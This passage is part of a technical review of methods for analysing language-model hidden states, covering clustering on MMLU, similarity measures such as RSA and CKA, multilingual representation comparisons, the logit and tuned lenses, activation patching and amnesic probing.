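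Their data were 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They recorded activations at the prompt's last token in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with no worked examples, with up to five, and after fine-tuning that brought accuracy close to the five-example level. They compared the clusters with the subjects and with the answer letters A to D using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives approximate values from the best early layer for subjects and from the later layers for answers.

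| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

With five examples, the clusters matched the subjects best at layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at that layer, more than 80% of the points came from a single subject. Related subjects, such as physics and chemistry, formed neighbouring clusters.

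Much of the match at layer 4 could come from repeated text. Doimo and colleagues took the worked examples from a set with only five per subject, so any two five-example prompts in the same subject contain the same five questions in a different order. A classifier that only counted words could probably identify the subject almost perfectly. Repeated examples don't easily explain why related subjects such as physics and chemistry group together, because each subject has its own examples, but shared vocabulary could.

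Fine-tuning changed the later layers more. In Llama 3 8B, a few large clusters between layers 20 and 30 held over 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the points in each cluster shared one answer letter. With five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model was about equally accurate, but its clusters barely matched the answers, so accurate answers don't require separate clusters. As Doimo and colleagues explain, the states for A and B can lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary without an empty region between them, in which case a linear probe would separate them but clustering would not.

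The estimated dimension peaked around layer 16 in Llama 3 8B, many layers after the clusters best matched the subjects. Subject is arguably an abstract property, so this fits poorly with the idea that the peak marks the first abstract representation, unless the early clusters reflect only vocabulary. Llama 2 7B had no peak in dimension, although its clusters changed at mid-depth much as they did in the other models. Density estimates become unreliable above roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, and the estimated dimension at the peak was between 14 and 21.

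### Measuring many models in the same way

Since these studies differ in their models, texts, tokens and measures, it is hard to tell which differences in their results matter. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tried to fix this by applying one protocol to 31 models and 30 text-embedding tasks. Six were ordinary language models and the rest were models trained to produce embeddings. They kept three measures separate:

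- The first follows the directions along which the states vary most and calculates how far these directions turn between layers.
- Neighbour retention is the overlap between a text's nearest neighbours in adjacent layers. If each layer has 10 neighbours and 5 are the same, the overlap is 5 out of 15 distinct texts, or 0.33.
- Final-layer alignment compares the groups that close neighbours form at each layer with the groups at the last layer.

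In the six language models, neighbour retention was 0.12 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. The difference was only 0.015 in embedding models built on encoders such as BERT. Jiang and colleagues pooled each model's states by its recommended method, if it had one, so differences in pooling may explain part of this contrast.

They also found that, across 25 embedding models, task performance had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the total turn from the first layer to the last and 0.58 with late neighbour retention. When they removed 20% of the eligible layers, performance fell by an average of 12.1% if they chose the layers at random, 6.1% if they chose those most like the last layer, 15.5% if they used neighbour retention and 21.3% if they used the turning of directions. So a measure can help identify a good model without helping to identify which of its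 layers matter. The removal tests covered only five models, one of them an ordinary language model.

The protocol includes neither intrinsic dimension nor entropy, so it can't show how the two relate. A direct test would calculate both on the same Llama states, across texts and within them, with and without the first token, and with and without centring.

### Geometry without labels

Measurements of dimension, entropy and clustering can't identify which abstraction a layer represents, even if they were perfect. Suppose a layer places four texts at the corners of a square, with topic varying along one side and tense along the other. A second layer could produce the same square with author and language varying instead. The two layers would have identical distances and eigenvalues, and so the same estimated dimension, entropy and clusters.

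Researchers need labels to identify which properties the dimension and clusters reflect. Cheng and colleagues interpreted the peak in dimension by training probes on labelled sentences, and Doimo and colleagues interpreted their clusters by comparing them with MMLU's subjects and answers. The labels covered sentence structure, coherence, sentiment, toxicity and school subjects. Neither study used labels to test whether the middle layers represent an analogy among four objects or the moral of a story, so the peak in dimension is not evidence that they do.

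Comparing matched sets of texts makes the geometry somewhat more informative. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* compares sentence types, such as those with coordinate versus subordinate clauses. If two sets differ only in clause type but their states at a layer differ in dimension, then the states at that layer depend on clause type. The same approach could work for Bogdan's valid and invalid analogies, which use identical words. But two sets can have the same dimension and still lie in different places, so equal dimensions wouldn't show that the layer lacks the distinction.

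## Testing similarity measures against known computations and behaviour

Since geometry alone can't identify what a layer represents, some researchers test similarity measures on networks whose computations they know, or check whether the scores predict behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) explains that such tests are necessary because the most popular measures disagree even on whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

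### Comparing patterns of similarity

The hidden states of two networks have no matching coordinates, so we can't compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the similarities between texts within each network. Researchers run the same $n$ texts through both networks. For each network, they calculate the similarity between the hidden states of every pair of texts, for example by cosine, which gives an $n \times n$ matrix. They then correlate the entries above the diagonal of one matrix with those of the other. The same steps work for two layers of one network.

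Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into wide use for neural networks. It starts by subtracting the average state from every state. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred states of the two layers, one text per row, then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ hold the dot products between texts, and

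$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

*SOTAlign* (2026) points out that this measure is the cosine between the two matrices written out as long vectors. It equals 1 when the layers differ only by a rotation, a reflection or uniform scaling. Other linear changes can lower it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. When the states have more coordinates than there are texts, a linear map can turn almost any set of states into any other, so a measure that ignored all such maps would score almost every pair of layers as alike.

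An invented example shows what both methods can miss. Take four stories, set in an office or a kitchen, with a moral about hindsight or patience. Layer P records the setting as 3 or −3 in one coordinate and the moral as 1 or −1 in another. The four states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and their dot products are

$$K_P = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 8 & -8 & -10\\ 8 & 10 & -10 & -8\\ -8 & -10 & 10 & 8\\ -10 & -8 & 8 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

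Layer Q records the same two properties with the sizes swapped, so the setting is 1 or −1 and the moral is 3 or −3. Layer R records only the setting, as 3 or −3.

| Layers compared | Properties they share | RSA (with cosine) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Setting and moral | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| P and R | Setting | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A linear probe can read both properties perfectly from either P or Q, but on both measures P scores as almost identical to R and quite different from Q. The setting accounts for 90% of the variance in P, so it determines nearly all of the result.

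### Features that a network computes equally well

Trained networks can be just as lopsided. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which extends the XOR pattern to four bits. The networks reported both features perfectly on new examples, and the final layer read both from the same hidden layer.

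To measure how strongly that hidden layer represented a feature $f$, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the states from the feature:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wf - h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the centred state and $W$ is the best linear predictor. A probe instead predicts the feature from the state, so it can be 100% accurate for a feature that explains very little of the variance. In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the easy feature's share of the variance at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%.

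The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when training started with the hard feature.

The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. A network can build XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "only the first or only the second", and these produce different intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance due to any pattern of the four relevant inputs. With this broader count, the gap disappeared in networks that learned the hard feature first, but remained large in networks that learned both features together.

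Other incidental details also affected how much variance a feature explained. Features present in only 10% of the training examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers trained on sequences of letters, simpler features again explained more variance just before the output, as did features the model had to report earlier in its answer.

Exceptions make the bias hard to correct for. One type of image network represented shape most strongly, although shape was the slowest feature to learn. With one common training method, moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature in fully trained small networks. In transformers trained on nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, dominated just before the output. So if the dominant feature differs between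 two parts of a model, the model hasn't necessarily lost one feature and gained another.

### What PCA and RSA miss

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which states vary most, and researchers often plot the top two. For these small networks, that plot shows two clean clusters that match the easy feature, but nothing about the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a network's hidden states, its output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four components.

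The network nevertheless made full use of the hard feature. The difference between the states predicted with and without a feature was added to or subtracted from the hidden state. This flipped the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variance. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output.

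RSA gave similarly misleading results when comparing networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave similar results.

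RSA correctly detects that the network trained on both features shares a computation with the easy-feature networks. But it would be wrong to conclude that they share everything important, or that two networks with low similarity must be doing different things.

The 2025 paper argues that a new measure won't easily solve this. Giving every direction equal weight would count noise as much as signal, since at most two directions in the two-feature network's hidden layer can affect its answers. Interventions provide better evidence, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another.

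Lampinen and colleagues discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each intermediate result can be recovered with the key but is designed to be unreadable without it. A system can thus carry out an orderly computation even if no simple probe could read its internal states. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats.

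The experiments used small networks, synthetic data and independent features, so the figures of 50% and 5% can't be applied to Llama, whose features overlap and depend on context. But the same concern applies to McGovern and colleagues' stories, because setting and vocabulary could easily account for much more of the variance than a shared moral does.

### One function, many arrangements

The networks in these experiments arrived at their representations through ordinary training. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much freedom the function itself leaves. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $h = W_1x$ and then $y = W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

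$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

so replacing the weights in this way changes every hidden state from $h$ to $Qh$ and leaves every output the same. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights ignore them or cancel them out. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the solutions that fit the training data best, and found that their hidden states can have almost any arrangement. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, the items' hidden states form the shape of an elephant.

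The freedom largely disappears when the sum of the squared weights is at its minimum. The task and data then completely determine the similarity matrix, and the states can vary only by rotation and reflection. The same is true if the hidden states and the output weights are as small as possible, but the resulting matrix is generally different. RSA can therefore give less than perfect similarity for two networks that compute the same function if each meets a different one of these constraints. If either network has one of the unconstrained solutions, the RSA score is little evidence of whether their functions match.

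Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden states in this way, which is one possible reason why trained networks often resemble each other. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict them this way, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom to change hidden activations in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged the activations of its 1,024 hidden neurons for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

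Their proof doesn't cover transformers. In Llama, many layers share the residual stream and RMSNorm limits how its coordinates can change, so there may be less freedom to change the states without changing the function. Training methods that keep weights small would reduce this freedom further. The proof shows that similar functions don't guarantee similar states, but not how far the two kinds of similarity diverge in an ordinary language model.

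### Ten languages in 21 models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested similarity measures on real language models. They took 21 decoder-only models from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3), with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and gave them 1,012 sentences in ten languages. They then scored how much the languages share a representation at each layer, using four measures:

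- CKA compares the averaged states of the sentences in one language with those of their translations in another.
- Average neuron correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate across translated sentence pairs, ignores the sign and averages over the coordinates.
- GMM dominance, written $\lambda$, keeps the directions that hold 98% of the variance among tokens and fits a Gaussian cloud to each language. It is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
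- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) uses each token's five nearest neighbours. It combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among those neighbours and the share of other languages that appear there at all. If the first is 40% and the second is 100%, their harmonic mean gives an ILO of 0.57.

As a behavioural benchmark, they fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages. They averaged the results to get the model's transfer score. If a model represents languages in a shared way, what it learns in English should carry over more easily.

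| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Without OPT | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

OPT is the only family without deliberate multilingual training, so leaving it out removes the easiest contrast. The values in the last column come from shuffling transfer scores only within each family. A low value means that the measure also helps to rank related models, not just to separate good families from bad ones. Only ILO clearly passed this test, and even it had no useful correlation within XGLM (−0.10 over five models).

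CKA did better at comparing languages within one model. The CKA score between English and another language had a median correlation of 0.47 with transfer to that language, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 21 models. So CKA does detect some sharing, but a model's average CKA doesn't indicate how well the model transfers.

The measures also peaked at very different layers. In Qwen3 8B, with layers numbered from 0 to 35, ANC peaked at layer 11, $\lambda$ at layer 14, ILO at layer 18 and CKA at layer 34. CKA peaked at the second-to-last layer in three models and at layer 0 in four others. Depending on the measure, the layer where languages converge could appear to be near the start, the middle or the end.

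### Language identity in layers scored as neutral

The middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model look almost language-neutral by the $\lambda$ measure. In Qwen3 8B, 90% of tokens at the peak layer fitted another language's cloud better than their own language's.

Holmström and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to identify the language. At the layers with high $\lambda$, a probe given only the high-variance directions was right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten languages. A probe given only the remaining directions, which $\lambda$ had discarded, was right 96% to 99% of the time. With the full states, accuracy was at least 96% at every layer of every model.

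At the peak layers of these models, just two directions held 98% of the variance, out of 1,024 to 5,120. Two was also the minimum that the method allowed, so one may have been enough. XGLM had the opposite problem. Its variance was spread over hundreds or thousands of directions and its $\lambda$ was close to zero, as if it shared nothing between languages:

| Model | Directions holding 98% of variance | $\lambda$ | ILO | CKA | Transfer score |
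|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Holmström and colleagues say that the models move language identity to low-variance directions, but it may not have moved at all. Language identity could occupy the same directions in every layer while massive activations appear at the first token of each text. Those few tokens could then account for nearly all the variance, leaving everything else, including language, in the remaining 2%. The dominant directions would separate first tokens from later ones, and a probe restricted to them would identify the language no better than chance. They didn't test this explanation, but repeating the analysis without the first tokens would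 be a simple check.

### Why CKA failed

Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's poor performance to anisotropy. The average cosine between random states was 0.99 in some models, and they argue that this shared direction inflates CKA. But according to their appendix, they centred every coordinate before calculating CKA. Centring removes any offset that all the states share, so the offset can't be the cause.

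Centring limits what CKA can show about languages. Suppose each French sentence's state equals its English translation's state plus a constant vector. Subtracting each language's average removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1, even though a probe could identify the language perfectly. ILO is calculated from neighbours after pooling the languages, so a large enough vector would reduce it to 0. CKA measures whether the two languages' states are arranged in the same pattern, not whether they overlap. Centring can't fully explain CKA's failure, though, because ANC also removes each language's average and still had a correlation of 0.84 with transfer.

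A few high-variance directions could do more damage. If almost all the variance in both languages lies along one direction, with the sentences at positions $a$ and $b$ along it, then $K \approx aa^\top$, $L \approx bb^\top$ and

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{(a\cdot b)^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

When a single direction dominates each set of states, CKA depends only on the squared correlation between the sentences' positions along those directions. The direction could simply reflect sentence length. If the first token has enormous values, averaging over the sentence divides them by the number of tokens, so the average depends mostly on length. Long sentences tend to have long translations, which would give a high CKA. ANC gives each coordinate equal weight, so a few huge ones would affect it less.

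This explanation fits Qwen3, SmolLM3 and most of BLOOM, but not OPT or XGLM, where CKA was about as high even though no small set of directions dominates. The explanation is uncertain even for the first three families, because the count of directions used individual tokens, while CKA used sentence averages. When Holmström and colleagues calculated $\lambda$ from sentence averages, it was zero at every layer of BLOOM, which would be surprising if the same language-free directions dominated the averages.

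Sample size may be part of the problem as well. Standard CKA is too high when states have many coordinates and there are few texts. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score of unrelated random data. For two sets of $N$ states with the same width $P$, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

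With 1,012 sentences, the formula gives 0.43 for the narrowest model that Holmström and colleagues studied and 0.83 for the widest. The actual scores all lay between 0.58 and 0.73. The formula assumes that variance is spread evenly over all the coordinates, which is unrealistic for a language model, and the inflation nearly vanishes when one direction dominates. The inflation should therefore be largest in OPT and XGLM, the families whose results dominant directions can't explain. CKA might be uninformative for different reasons in different families, but nobody has tested this on these models.

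A corrected version, debiased CKA, would help to settle it. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Standard CKA was just as high when they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, while debiased CKA was zero for both the original and the shuffled recordings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a language model's averaged states, or shuffling them across texts, raised standard CKA but not debiased CKA. Running both versions on Holmström and colleagues' sentences, with and without standardised coordinates, would separate the effects of sample size and dominant directions.

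There are also reasons to be cautious about ILO's success. Models in the same family share much of their data and design, so Holmström and colleagues estimate that the effective sample for comparing families is closer to five than 21. Their results are correlations, which diverse training data could explain by improving both sharing and transfer. Transfer also depends on the task format, the vocabulary that languages have in common and how much of each language a model saw in training. The ten languages are all fairly well resourced. ILO may also have an advantage because it measures local mixing of languages, which transfer depends on, though Holmström and colleagues point out that the same argument would favour $\lambda$. They therefore recommend ILO as the measure that best withstood their checks, but don't regard it as validated.

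### When different inputs look alike

Researchers often call a middle layer abstract because texts that differ on the surface, such as translations or differently worded stories, have similar hidden states there. This similarity isn't evidence that the surface details have gone, because a layer can bring translations close together and still encode their language clearly. At the layers where languages mixed most, as measured by ILO, a probe could still identify the language at least 96% of the time.

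A weaker claim, that the layer also represents what the texts have in common, can still be true. Researchers can test it by checking whether a probe for the common property works across the surface difference. They could train a probe for meaning on English sentences and test it on French ones, then train another probe at the same layer to identify the language. If both succeed, the layer represents meaning in a form that carries over between languages, and also represents which language the text is in. For parallel stories, they could train a probe to recognise a moral in office stories and test it on kitchen stories.

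Comparisons between models have the same limits. Gandikota and colleagues found a match between Llama models of different sizes, but it could come mostly from a few high-variance properties, such as topic or length.

A rise in similarity from one layer to the next is also ambiguous. In layer P of the invented example, stories with the same moral but different settings have a cosine of −0.8, although a probe could recover the moral perfectly. If a study found such negative cosines in the early layers of Llama and higher ones in the middle layers, the model might first encode the moral in the middle layers, or it might encode the moral throughout and the part of the activations that encodes the setting might have shrunk. Training a probe for the moral at each layer would distinguish these explanations.

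## Reading and altering hidden states with the model's own layers

Probes and similarity measures come from outside the model, so their scores depend partly on the tool. Researchers can instead use the model's own layers to process the hidden state. They can send a middle layer's state straight to the output layer and see which words it makes most likely. They can also change the state, run the remaining layers, and see how the prediction changes.

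### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After its last layer, a Llama-style model normalises the state and takes its dot product with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer:

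$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the output vectors. The model's real logits also depend on everything that the later layers add:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a^k + m^k\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answer from labelled examples as a probe can. But it detects only information that already favours particular next words.

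A toy model has two words, "hot" and "cold", whose output vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Layer 12 encodes the answer "hot" as (0, 5) and "cold" as (0, −5). The lens gives each word 50% for both states, although a linear probe could tell them apart perfectly. If layer 13 moves the value into the first coordinate, the state for "hot" becomes (5, 0) and the lens gives "hot" 94%. Layer 13 only changed the answer's format, but the lens makes the answer seem to first appear there.

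Real models have similar problems. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top prediction was often the current input token in more than half the layers. The lens is also biased towards some words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

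Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix and an offset for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens was less biased and predicted the next word better in every model family tested. Removing the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions from the hidden states also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output.

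The tuned lens is a probe whose labels are the model's own predictions. In the toy model, $A_{12}$ could learn to move the second coordinate into the first, as layer 13 does. The tuned lens would then show the answer one layer before the model itself makes that move. The tuned lens can therefore perform some of the later layers' computation, while the raw lens can miss information that is present.

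### English in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the raw lens on Llama 2, whose training data were 89.7% English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the translation blank. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of each directly from the lens. In the 80-layer model, its predictions went through three phases:

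| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

When Llama translated "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers before the Chinese word appeared. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers represent concepts, and that the nearest output vectors belong to English words because the training data were mostly English. They don't conclude that Llama translates into English first, since most of the middle-layer state was unrelated to the output vectors and could hold a lot that the lens can't detect. The lens also can't distinguish a state that encodes the word "flower" from one that encodes the concept and happens to point towards that word. The intermediate English stage was less clear when the model only had to repeat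 a Chinese word, as the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English.

They avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to predict the final Chinese word will learn to turn an English-like state into Chinese, which would hide the effect.

The language a hidden state appears to represent depends heavily on the tool used to read it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the raw lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe to the same hidden states in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Like the $\lambda$ measure of language sharing, the geometric probe tests which language's Gaussian cloud a state fits best. The raw lens gave the strongest tilt towards English, while the tuned lens and the geometric probe gave results closer to the languages in the task. English was also less prominent relative to other languages in models with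 more multilingual training. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which tool is right, because nobody knows the true "internal language" of a state.

The results may be compatible. The geometric probe is trained on texts in each language, so it can detect traces of the input language, and linear probes can identify that language at nearly every layer. A state could contain clear traces of French and still lie closest to an English output vector. Neither fact shows that the English part affects the answer.

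### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching tests this kind of effect by swapping hidden states between runs. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used it to ask whether models keep narrow and broad categories in different layers. One of their examples takes three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The researchers save the state of "turmeric" after every layer.
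2. In the original run, the model processes "The color of a cherry is". They record the logit for "yellow".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the cherry sentence again. After layer 5, for example, they replace the state of "cherry" with the state of "turmeric" from the same layer. The later layers run as usual, and they record the logit for "yellow" again.

The effect at layer $\ell$ is the change in that logit:

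$$\Delta(\ell) = z_{\text{yellow}}(\text{patched at } \ell) - z_{\text{yellow}}(\text{original})$$

If the logit rises from 2 to 7, the effect is 5. Repeating the patched run for every layer gives a layer profile.

The shape of this profile depends partly on how information moves through the sentence. A patch right after the embeddings is much like typing "turmeric" instead of "cherry", so it can have a large effect even though no layer has processed the word yet. A patch after the last layer has no effect, because the model predicts the colour from the last token, "is", and no attention block remains to bring information there from "cherry". At some point between these layers, the last token has already received the information used to predict the colour, so changing the noun is too late to affect the prediction.

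### Narrow categories before broad ones

Almeida and colleagues had the chatbot Grok-3 arrange WordNet nouns for animals, foods and trees into 30 small hierarchies. This gave them 241 concepts and 892 source prompts, which one person checked. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

To assign each noun a depth, they took the five layers with the largest effects and calculated a centre of gravity:

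$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta(\ell_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta(\ell_j)}}$$

They averaged this over the nouns in each concept, then compared each broad concept, such as food, with the narrower ones directly below it, such as dish. Their headline result is that the narrower concept came first around 61% to 78% of the time. Only 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category fall within that range:

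| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

The results range from 22% to 89%, and a random order would give 50%. At the 0.05 level, 16 of the 18 results were significant on a Wilcoxon test, which takes into account the size of the differences, and 14 on a binomial test, which only counts how often the narrower concept came first. Llama 2's result for trees has a p-value of 0.999 because the tests could only detect narrow concepts coming first. A test for the reverse order would have been significant.

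The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The tree data contain 45 pairs but only six broad concepts, each paired with seven or eight narrower ones on average. If one broad concept has an unusually high or low centre of gravity, it affects all of its pairs, but the tests treat the pairs as independent. Word frequency could also contribute. Almeida and colleagues found it was related to the order in 6 of the 12 combinations where they could check.

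The results for attention heads were much weaker. The researchers patched one head at a time, replacing the vector that the head copies from the noun. Narrow concepts came first significantly often in only 6 of the 18 combinations, and the percentages ranged from 0% to about 80%. Almeida and colleagues suggest that concepts are spread across heads, though they acknowledge that patching a single head may have too little effect to show any order.

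The layer results therefore moderately support an order from narrow to broad concepts in these models. They can't confirm Bogdan's order from single objects to relations and analogies, because a broad category such as food is still a single concept.

### What a patch can locate

Patching moves hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't show which layer's weights store a fact. Almeida and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as showing where models store concepts.

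Suppose a patch after layer 5 makes the model answer "yellow". The weights of layer 3 may link turmeric to yellow, in which case the saved state already includes the colour. Or the saved state may only identify the spice, and the weights of layer 10 may add the colour later. The patch at layer 5 would have the same effect in both cases. The turmeric sentence also contains the word "yellow", which attention could have copied into the noun's state, so the model might not need to know the spice's colour. Copying wouldn't explain another example, in which the source sentence describes a bagel as a round bread with a hole and the answer is "brown".

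The centre of gravity measures the range of layers in which replacing the noun still changes the answer. A higher value for "food" than for "dish" could mean that the broader concept takes longer to form, or that the model keeps reading from the noun's position until a later layer.

Which layers seem important also depends on what the intervention changes. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic with months, days and clock times, interventions centred on the input had larger effects in earlier layers, while those centred on the output had larger effects in later ones.

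A patch can change the output without carrying the information researchers are looking for. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show this in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They chose passages the model translated well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they also copied in the state from a good run on an unrelated passage.

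When the good run was a translation into English, patching began to switch the output to English between layers 15 and 16. The unrelated state worked as well as the matching one. At layer 16, both raised the score against the English reference by 28.5 points on a 100-point text-overlap measure, so the patch supplied the language rather than the meaning of the passage.

The meaning began to transfer one layer later. On four-option reading questions, accuracy with the matching state rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated state stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Switches to specific languages other than English came around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but at different layers.

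The main result supports the idea that English comes first, and it doesn't rely on the logit lens. Because the researchers patched only the last token, layer 17 may be where attention brings the meaning of a passage to that position, rather than where Gemma works it out.

Almeida and colleagues made no such comparison. Replacing "cherry" with almost any other noun removes a reason to answer "red", and that alone might raise the logit for "yellow". Patching in the state of something green would show how large this effect is.

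### Removing a property

Instead of inserting information, researchers can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, on the last-layer states of BERT. They then removed the direction that the probe used. For a single direction $\hat{w}$ of length one, this means

$$h' = h - (\hat{w}\cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict the words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

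| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Basic part of speech | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
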